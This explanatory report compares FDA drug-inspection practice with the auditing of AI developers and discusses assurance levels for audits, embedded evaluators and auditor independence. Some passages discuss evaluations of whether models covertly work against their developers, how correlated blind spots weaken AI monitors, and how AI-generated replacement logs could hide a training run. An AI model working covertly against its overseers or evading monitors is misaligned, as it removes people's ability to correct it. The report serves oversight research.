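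The guidelines are voluntary and cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

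OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders examine some of the underlying evidence. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month assessment by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo will receive checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and records of interventions during training. The claims it will assess include that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Apollo can confirm the second claim only if OpenAI's monitoring logs are nearly complete.

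## Batch records and inspections in drug manufacturing

Apollo Research will see only the evidence that OpenAI has agreed to provide. By contrast, federal rules list what companies that make medicines for the US market must record while making each batch, and inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may enter the factory, read the records and copy them. The manufacturing rules, in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, date from 1978, and the rules on computer records, in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, date from 1997. Some companies have since falsified records in many ways, and inspectors have learned where to look for signs of this.

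### From the recipe to the release

The manufacturer starts with a master record, the complete instructions for making one batch of a given size. The record is meant to keep batches uniform, according to eCFR's *Master production and control records*. It covers the ingredients and their weights, every step, the tests, and the specifications the product must meet. It also states the theoretical yield (what a batch would produce with no losses) and the upper and lower yield limits beyond which the manufacturer must investigate.

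For each batch, staff take a checked copy of the master record and fill it in as they work. eCFR's *Batch production and control records* requires the dates, the machines, the batch number and weight of every ingredient, the test results and the labels. The record must also identify who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it. Requiring a second person makes it harder for one employee to invent a step, but it offers little protection if both answer to a manager who wants the batch finished.

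The yield also needs two people, one to calculate it and one to verify it, under Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculation of yield* (2013). Take an invented batch of 600 kilograms of powder, which a machine presses into tablets of 600 milligrams:

Theoretical yield: 600 kilograms ÷ 600 milligrams = 1,000,000 tablets

Actual yield: 968,000 tablets, or 96.8 per cent

If the master record allows a yield of 97 to 101 per cent, the company has to explain any yield below that range. Staff may have spilled powder or misread a scale. A yield of 104 per cent would be at least as worrying, because tablets from another batch may have got mixed in.

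Under eCFR's *Production record review*, the company's quality unit must review and approve all production and control records before the company releases a batch. Someone with the authority to stop the batch therefore sees any discrepancy in time to do so.

The company must keep the batch record for at least a year after the batch expires, according to eCFR's *General requirements*. For tablets made in January 2027 with a shelf life of three years, that means until at least January 2031. The retention period is tied to how long the product is in use, as it was in New York's repealed clause on AI test records.

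Manufacturers also keep some of the material itself. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a reserve sample from each lot of active ingredient in every shipment, containing at least twice the quantity needed for most of the required tests. A similar rule covers the finished drug. If someone disputes a result years later, the company or the FDA can test the sample again.

Laboratories that compare a generic drug with the original must keep samples of both for five years so that the FDA can check their results. Yet missing samples are one of the most common findings when the agency inspects these laboratories, according to FDA's *Retention Samples*. Eglovitch's *Indian firm warned for litany of violations related to API manufacturing* describes missing batch records and destroyed samples at Indiana Chem-Port.

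### What the FDA expects of a record

FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the agency judges records kept under its manufacturing rules, known as current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). Records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate (ALCOA).

| Quality | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
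| Attributable | The record identifies who did the work | Several analysts share one login |
| Legible | A reader can make out every entry, including corrected ones | A correction covers the old figure |
| Contemporaneous | Staff made the entry while doing the work | An analyst copies results from scrap paper, then throws the paper away |
| Original or a true copy | Nothing from the original is missing | A printout leaves out part of a graph |
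| Accurate | The entry matches what happened | An operator signs for a step that nobody performed |

The FDA's definition of data integrity includes completeness, which the acronym ALCOA leaves out, and much of the agency's guidance concerns it. One method in the guidance is to number blank forms. If a supervisor hands out 40 forms and gets 39 back, someone has to explain the missing one. Without the numbers, an employee could throw away a form with a bad result and fill in a clean one.

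The guidance also prohibits "testing into compliance", which means testing sample after sample until one passes. Some laboratories had disguised this by running real samples during supposed trials of the instrument. Even if an investigation shows that a result was invalid, the result stays in the batch record with the reason for excluding it. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that ran a test of hazardous knowledge ten times and reported one score would have to keep all ten and justify leaving out the other nine.

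The rules require an audit trail for electronic records. The computer must generate the trail and time-stamp each entry (eCFR), and changes must not obscure earlier information (Code of Federal Regulations, 2003). The 2018 guidance recommends that the system administrator not be responsible for the records' content, since an administrator may be able to alter files and settings. It also calls for reviewers to read the audit trail along with the record.

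Manufacturers complained about the electronic rules much as stockbrokers did about write-once storage. According to the FDA, they were concerned that some interpretations of the rules would greatly increase costs and discourage new technology without much benefit to public health. In 2003 the agency decided not to strictly enforce some of the requirements, including those on audit trails, but companies still had to meet the underlying manufacturing rules.

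### The power to enter and the cost of refusing

The law on drug inspections covers "all things therein", meaning everything in the factory that bears on whether its drugs comply. The FDA interprets this to include electronic communications, such as an email authorising the release of a batch. Companies must let inspectors copy electronic data as well as read it. Inspectors also routinely ask for documents that the manufacturing rules do not require, such as shipping records, if these help them reconstruct what happened.

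If a company delays, limits or refuses an inspection, the law may treat its drugs as "adulterated", even if nobody has found anything wrong with them. FDA's *Divi's Laboratories Ltd. (Unit II) MARCS-CMS 518434* (2017), a warning letter to an Indian manufacturer, applies this rule. The FDA can then put such a company on an import alert, which lets officials stop its products at the border without testing them. Refusing an inspection is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first offence, but prosecutors would have trouble reaching a manager abroad.

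*FDA warns Chinese drugmaker for refusing access during inspection* (RAPS, 2024) describes a company that would not let inspectors examine its equipment. The FDA put the company's products on an import alert that August. But the FDA does not always block everything a company makes. When it issued an import alert for Divi's, it exempted 10 products, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA warning scorches Divi's Labs for refusing to cough up API records*, presumably because patients needed them. A regulator might similarly hesitate to withdraw an AI model that hospitals depended on.

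The FDA can also demand records without visiting. In November 2024 it warned another Chinese manufacturer after reviewing documents the company had sent, according to ECA's *Another FDA Warning Letter Based on Review of Records*. The company had relied on its suppliers' certificates without adequately testing its raw materials. A remote review can find a missing test if the company's records are honest, but it is a much weaker check on a company willing to fabricate a record of the test.

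### Following one batch through a plant

In the factory, an inspector can take a single batch record and look for evidence of each entry that its author did not control.

One way to check a batch record is to compare it with data from the machines. If the record says that an operator ran a mixer from 10:00 to 10:30, the mixer's control panel may have its own log. In August 2019 an investigator made this comparison at Apollo Health and Beauty Care, a Canadian manufacturer of non-prescription drugs. FDA's *Apollo Health And Beauty Care, Inc. MARCS-CMS 593033* (2019) reports several discrepancies between operators' entries and the machine data, including a step recorded at a time when the equipment was not running. The quality unit acknowledged that operators did not carry out the step as the record described.

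Inspectors had spent several years comparing written records with data stored in laboratory instruments, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, but at Apollo they used data from production equipment. The company offered to check randomly chosen batch records against the machine data in future. The FDA considered this inadequate because Apollo had not established how widespread the false entries were or why operators had made them.

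Divi's got into trouble over its laboratory tests. Its chemists used chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and shows each as a peak on a graph. The software could be set to ignore certain periods of a test, and in two of the tests that inspectors reviewed, it ignored four separate periods. An impurity that appeared during one of them might not have shown up in the results.

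Inspectors who visited in late 2016 found Divi's had switched on the audit trail for some of its systems only the day before they arrived. They asked for the audit-trail data from all the chromatography systems and received spreadsheets with highlighted cells, inconsistent date formats and no timestamps. Software does not export data in that form, so the inspectors could tell that someone had edited the files. When they asked for the originals, the company said it could not provide them. They also found at least one of the requested records shredded in the rubbish.

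An audit trail is also of little use if nobody reads it. PharmaCompass' *FDA cites data-integrity concerns at Mylan, product quality issues at Indoco* describes a plant in Nashik, India, where the audit trails were turned on and contained error signals suggesting that test data had been lost or deleted. The quality unit had not investigated these signals.

An inspector can check a plant's storeroom to compare the ingredients it bought with those it used. Suppose a plant received 1,000 kilograms of an active ingredient and has 40 left, but its batch records account for only 900. At 10 kilograms per batch, the missing 60 kilograms would be enough for six unrecorded batches. The plant would find it harder to hide the gap because the supplier's invoices also show how much it bought.

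A plant's waste may contain its most revealing documents, since anyone who replaces a record has to get rid of the old one. At the Indian company Strides's plant, an investigator found a blue binder in a 55-gallon drum in the scrap yard. FDA's *Strides Pharma Science Limited MARCS-CMS 576722* (2019) says that the binder held batch records for US drugs, some dated only seven days before the inspection. Several bags of other manufacturing documents were waiting to be shredded. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Strides On Data Integrity* raised the question of whether the binder was a sign of deeper problems. Strides said that the binder had reached the scrap yard inadvertently. The FDA objected that the quality unit had not checked the documents before staff threw them away, but it did not claim that the records in the binder were false.

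The evidence against Unexo Lifesciences, in New Delhi, was much stronger. In May 2024 inspectors found torn batch records in plastic bags on the roof. FDA's *Unexo Lifesciences, Private Limited MARCS-CMS 688163* (2024) reports that some were incomplete duplicates, with the same batch numbers and issue dates as records the company had already handed over. Managers admitted that they lacked some batch records for drugs they had released, and that staff had prepared some "retrospectively" for the inspectors.

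An analyst at Unexo, who could not be reached, had taken home the only computer said to hold all the electronic manufacturing data. There was no backup. The quality manager's laptop was brought in, but someone had apparently deleted all its recent files. Unexo later told the FDA that it had reconciled its batch records for every unexpired US batch. This did not reassure the FDA, because Unexo had created records during an inspection and could also have created the ones it was now reconciling.

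There is similar evidence from other companies. At Granules, another Indian manufacturer, drivers tried to leave with three truckloads of scrap on the first day of an inspection. Fierce Pharma's *Granules India scolded over truckloads of torn manufacturing documents* reports that the scrap included pieces of signed and dated records. At Polydrug, a torn page in the rubbish differed from the official batch record, according to RAPS. Fortune India describes an analyst at Intas who destroyed records with acetic acid.

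People who falsify records sometimes admit it. *FDA Warns Chinese OTC Drug Manufacturer for Falsifying Documents* (Brennan, 2019) reports that managers at Ningbo Huize, a Chinese sunscreen maker, admitted falsifying documents "for the purpose of this inspection", including batch records for several drugs.

### Ranbaxy and the employee who came first

In the best-known case, an employee discovered the fraud before inspectors did. Dinesh Thakur worked for Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest generic drug makers. In an internal review, he found that the company had invented data to win approval for its products. He resigned in 2005 and contacted the FDA that summer.

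The FDA learned from Thakur which products and records to question, but the case still took years. It blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008. In May 2013 the company's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in total. Thakur received about $48 million under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

An employee may have watched colleagues alter results for years, which an inspector could miss during a week-long visit. The FDA therefore invites reports of suspected falsification, and its guidance requires companies to investigate internal tips fully, whoever they come from, rather than handle them informally. In its letter to Unexo, the agency also asked whether the company would appoint an officer to receive anonymous complaints.

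### How well inspections work

Warning letters show that inspectors can detect false records, but not how many they miss, because a company that forged its records well would not receive a letter for forgery.

Advance notice is an obvious weakness in inspections. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers in December 2019 that inspections in the United States were almost always unannounced, while foreign manufacturers could get up to 12 weeks' notice. FDA staff based in India and China made some surprise visits, but they carried out only 10 per cent of the inspections in India and 27 per cent of those in China. The GAO also found that inspectors abroad generally relied on translators provided by the company they were inspecting.

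The FDA tried surprise inspections in India in 2014 and 2015. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections ending in the most serious classification rose by almost 60 per cent. This suggests that surprise visits uncover more serious problems, but the FDA did not publish a proper evaluation, and the pilot had no control group. Inspectors may also have chosen plants they already suspected.

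Even if surprise caused the whole increase, most of the fraud could have gone undetected. Suppose 20 of every 100 plants falsify records and announced inspections catch five of them. A 60 per cent increase would raise that to eight and leave 12 undetected.

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though the foreign plants had advance notice. The comparison is imperfect because the agency chooses many of the plants it inspects according to risk. Pink Sheet reports that experts expected closer scrutiny of foreign plants but thought staff shortages and enforcement difficulties might slow the change. Staffing was already a problem, and the GAO reported in November 2024 that the FDA had carried out 36 per cent fewer drug inspections in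 the 2023 financial year than in 2019.

One early example seems to be a July 2025 visit to a toothpaste and deodorant factory in Daman, India. RAPS reports that inspectors arrived without notice and found broken windows and water damage near open processing lines. A company with 12 weeks' warning could have repaired the windows, but perhaps could not have corrected a badly designed building.

There is some evidence that inspection results predict quality. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) found that medical device plants with poor inspection results went on to have more product recalls, but that the results became less informative when the same inspector kept returning to a plant. The study did not cover drug plants, and recalls are an imperfect measure of quality because companies decide on many of them themselves. Still, the finding about repeat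 visits is a reason to rotate inspectors.

Correcting the problems can take a long time. The FDA closed the Divi's case less than seven months after its warning letter, but took 31 months to close Apollo's (FDA, *Apollo Health And Beauty Care, Inc. MARCS-CMS 593033*, 2022) and almost four years to close Strides's (FDA, *Strides Pharma Science Limited MARCS-CMS 576722*, 2023). The pandemic probably accounts for part of the delay, because it interrupted foreign inspections.

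### Batches and training runs

Most parts of this system have some equivalent in AI development.

| Drug manufacturing | Nearest equivalent in a training run | How the equivalent differs |
|---|---|---|
| Master record | Planned settings and code | Engineers often change them during the run |
| Batch record | Job logs, settings, engineers' logbook | No law in force lists what it must contain |
| Second signature | A colleague's approval of a code change | An AI agent may have written or reviewed the change |
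| Yield reconciliation | Chip-hour reconciliation | Small unexplained shares can hide a whole run |
| Ingredient stores | Data manifest and token totals | A developer can copy data without using any up |
| Machine logs | Cluster job logs, power readings | The developer may control the logs on its own cluster |
| Reserve samples | Checkpoints | Tests do not use them up, but they are bulky and secret |
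| Numbered blank forms | An index of planned tests, lodged with an outsider | No law in force requires one |
| Approval by the quality unit | Internal safety review before release | The developer largely decides what the reviewers must read |
| Discarded papers | Deleted files and the storage system's log of deletions | Deletion may leave no trace if nobody keeps that log |

Checking machine logs is probably the most useful practice to borrow. Apollo's operators could write anything in the batch record, but they had apparently not thought about what the control panel stored. An inspector of an AI training run could compare the official account of the run with records that engineers keep for practical reasons, such as temperature readings and repair tickets.

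Checkpoints are better than reserve samples for checking how a product was made. An inspector with two checkpoints and the training data can re-run that part of the training, whereas testing a tablet can show what it contains but not whether an operator followed every step. Reserve samples have the advantage that they cost almost nothing to store and reveal few secrets.

Unexo's rewritten records were discovered partly because the torn originals were still on the roof. An AI developer could use a model to produce a consistent set of replacement logs in minutes and delete the originals, leaving no paper behind. To detect this, an inspector would need a log of deletions that the developer cannot edit, or hashes of the original logs deposited with an outside party during the run.

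### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug factory makes the same product repeatedly, so an inspector can compare each batch with earlier ones. If 200 batches of a tablet had an average yield of 98.4 per cent and a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 0.4 percentage points, a yield of 96.8 per cent would be four standard deviations below the average, and an inspector would want to know why. A developer trains a flagship model only once, so if its utilisation or loss curve looks odd, there is no comparable set of earlier runs to check it against. Smaller experiments offer some guidance, though they used different hardware settings and often a different design.

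Drug manufacturers also have to show that their process works before they sell the product, so a departure from the master record is a warning sign in itself. AI training is closer to research, and Meta's engineers could hardly have completed OPT-175B without changing settings during training. An AI inspector therefore cannot treat every change as a violation, but can check whether engineers recorded the change and the reason for it at the time. Requiring advance approval for each change would slow the work considerably, while requiring engineers to record changes would add very little work.

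The products also differ in how fully they can be tested. A chemist can test whether a tablet contains 500 milligrams of the active ingredient, within a permitted margin, and how quickly it dissolves. No comparable specification exists for everything a general-purpose model might do. Process records could therefore be more important for AI than for drugs, because testing a model establishes less about it. Drug regulators already rely on process records partly because manufacturers cannot test every tablet, since testing destroys it.

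A batch record is useful because chemists know how the manufacturing process affects the drug. If a mixer ran for 10 minutes instead of 30, the ingredient may be unevenly distributed, and some tablets may be too strong. Nobody can yet predict from a training log whether a model will deceive its users. A complete and accurate record of a training run would help investigators find the cause of a problem they already knew about, but it would be a poor basis for certifying that the model was safe.

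Inspection powers are also much newer and weaker for AI. The FDA can enter a factory, and its inspectors are public employees whose pay does not depend on the manufacturer. The European Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, and New York's DIGIT has no express right to the underlying records. The rule that makes a drug "adulterated" when its manufacturer obstructs an inspection would be fairly easy to copy. A law could bar a developer from selling a model until it hands over the training records an inspector has lawfully requested.

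Such a ban would work only for models that a company sells. A foreign drug factory needs access to American customers, so the FDA can punish it at the border without help from the factory's own government. A developer that uses a model only to write its own software doesn't sell the model, so a regulator would need fines, court orders or control over the computing supply, all of which would be harder to apply than an import alert.

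## Auditors: access, independence and cost

Unlike FDA inspectors, most outsiders who examine AI developers' records work for private organisations. Their agreements with the developer determine what they may read, whom they may question and what they may publish. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same claim and reach conclusions of very different strength.

If a developer claims that it trained no model with more than 10^26 operations last year, an auditor who receives only a manager's signed statement can report that the company made the claim. An auditor who reads a sample of job logs can also report that the sampled jobs are consistent with it. To conclude that the claim is true, an auditor would need the logs of every cluster and some assurance that nobody had edited them or left a cluster off the list.

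### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What could still escape | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an API, written statements, interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed runs; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
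| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training and test logs, compute records, some training data, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models and training data, detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed runs, if the compute accounting is good enough | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
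| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced visits, several separately chosen teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the developer's own tests, so they might catch a developer that ran a test ten times and reported the lowest score. But they assume that the developer is not actively deceiving them, so one that showed them genuine logs from one cluster and never mentioned another could pass.

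Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under that recommendation, audits of even the leading companies could not rule out a hidden training run. The dates for the two higher levels look optimistic, because Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such assessments. They know what developers currently let outsiders see, but their employers would also benefit from more demand for audits.

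The paper makes a convincing case for auditing whole companies rather than single models. An auditor may correctly find that a developer's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only the developer's staff use. Testing the public product would not reveal that such a model exists, but records of how the company allocated its chips could.

More access does not help much if the records are unreliable. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that even full access to a model's internals is insufficient when nobody can vouch for the files. The paper also grades auditors on whether they share software with the company they audit, because two systems built on the same AI model are likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose a developer's monitoring software misses 10 per cent of faults, and the auditor's AI model also misses 10 per cent:

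Faults that both miss, if their errors are unrelated: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent

Faults that both miss, if their errors have a correlation of 0.5: 0.01 + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 5.5 per cent

An auditor who used the developer's own model could therefore overlook several times as many faults as one who used an unrelated model. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack took this risk when they had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that such AI analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

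### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An auditor with excellent access may still have a reason to ignore what it finds. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides some of the best evidence on this problem, from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator.

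Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, some auditors probably did not take all the required samples. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples.

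All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that 233 of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit
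- a technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings
- from the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were

The researchers also had the agency repeat readings at a sample of plants in the old system, and found that 29 per cent of audits there falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, which suggests the incentives had changed their behaviour.

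The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not tell how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. According to 3ie, which supported the study, the results persuaded Gujarat's regulator to adopt random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in a revised scheme dated January 2015.

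### What could work for AI

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of AI audits, cites the Gujarat trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the company they audit does not pay them. Central payment would be the easiest of the four changes to copy. A government could pay the auditors from a levy on each large developer. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require payment from a source other than the developer, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

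An auditor that refuses payment from a developer can still depend on it for access. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking no money from OpenAI for an assessment it agreed to in November 2026, but it needs OpenAI's permission for the larger assessment that both hope will follow. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may believe its future access depends on favourable findings.

Random assignment would be harder because there are so few developers and auditors. Under rules in other professions, a client is considered a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get 16.7 per cent of its fees from each. Developers would also know every auditor they might be assigned, and could offer its staff jobs. Many experts already own shares in the companies they would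 audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but let other team members hold them if they disclosed this.

Repeat checks would suit questions with definite answers. Two teams can add up the same job logs, compare the same hashes or re-run the same segment of training. But they may reasonably disagree about whether a developer tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous capability. If an auditor's pay depended on agreeing with the second team, it might try to guess that team's opinion instead of forming its own.

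Gujarat's regulator could also fine plants, close them or cut off their water and electricity, so they had good reason to fear an accurate report. A more accurate audit of an AI developer would probably have less effect if nobody could act on it.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They should also bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the reports from the internal team and the external reviewer.

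The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of independence and no audit methods, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. A company could choose and pay its own auditor, keep the report secret and still claim to comply. The accord also includes no penalties, although it suggests that governments might later turn the commitments into law. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual audits from 2028.

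Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access similar to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The agreements that followed differ considerably.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
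| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI approves which employees the team may question |
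| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. Six METR employees have company computers and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report from October. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR may not see the model's architecture, which is a serious limit for an audit of training records. If that restriction covers the number of parameters, METR cannot estimate training compute from the model and would have to rely on hardware records.

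OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access may include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

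OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI do intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. But Zvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would be central to a documentation audit. He also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed, ostensibly over information shared in an outside collaboration, argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they may make current employees more cautious about talking to outsiders.

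METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. OpenAI's evaluators can examine a few areas in depth, but mostly cannot follow the evidence into the rest of the company. Neither company appears to have offered the complete compute accounting that an auditor would need to rule out a hidden run.

The agreements give readers some help in judging what the evaluators missed. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Zvi reports that Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.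 If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

State governments are starting to regulate AI auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency bring experts together to write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license auditors. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group whose staff contributed to some of these bills.

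*Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI developers, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The list of contributors also shows how small the pool of experts is. One has since moved to the California office that receives developers' risk summaries, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. A fourth works at Transluce. These moves are not evidence of bias, and a strict ban on auditors with ties to developers or regulators would exclude many of the people qualified to do the work.

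### Friendly auditors

Auditors can become dependent on a client through social ties as well as payment. Gujarat's auditors visited a plant for about a day at a time, but embedded evaluators may share an office with a developer's staff for months. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends.

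Replacing the auditors regularly would reduce this danger, but each new team would have to learn how the company's systems work. *Outsider Oversight* notes that auditors gain more useful knowledge of a company the longer they work with it. A developer could keep the same audit organisation for several years but change the lead auditor more often, and have a second organisation repeat part of the work.

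According to a news report that Zvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still do excellent research on OpenAI's models, but a regulator should hesitate to accept it as an independent auditor of OpenAI, which might make another offer.

### Trade secrets and redactions

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. A thief who obtained a model's parameters could run it without the developer's safeguards, and an auditor who works for several competitors could accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. Every extra person with access adds some risk, and a small non-profit may have weaker security than the company it audits.

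Developers usually protect sensitive material by having auditors work on their premises, using monitored computers, and by splitting the material among them so that nobody sees everything. Companies considering a merger already share secrets in this way. Software can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential files. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft, though Brundage and colleagues say the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use. Auditors don't need to handle a model's parameters to check job logs, hashes and cloud bills.

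Control over publication is harder to resolve. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers commercially sensitive. If an auditor found that a developer had used 40 per cent more compute than it declared, the finding itself would be commercially sensitive by that standard. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor whom Krywko interviewed, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

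An auditor could avoid some redactions by publishing a conclusion without the exact figure, such as "the declared compute was more than a quarter too low", and giving the figure to a regulator. If the developer still objected, someone other than the developer should decide. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over access, which could also cover redactions.

A good audit report should also identify conclusions that depend on evidence readers cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does this for an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR notes that the risk report relies substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and that its own review did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

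### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. An audit at either of the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as loose and very uncertain. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and a $5 million audit 1 per cent. The largest developers would pay a much smaller share. Even the cheapest audit might burden a small company, which is a good reason to exempt it.

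The staff time an audit takes may matter more to a large developer than the fee. If an audit took a tenth of the working time of 20 employees for four months, it would take eight months of one person's work. The engineers who can explain an odd training log are often the ones needed to fix the fault behind it, and a company that had to satisfy several auditors might assign its best safety researchers to write documents. Staff might also avoid recording doubts that an auditor could later quote.

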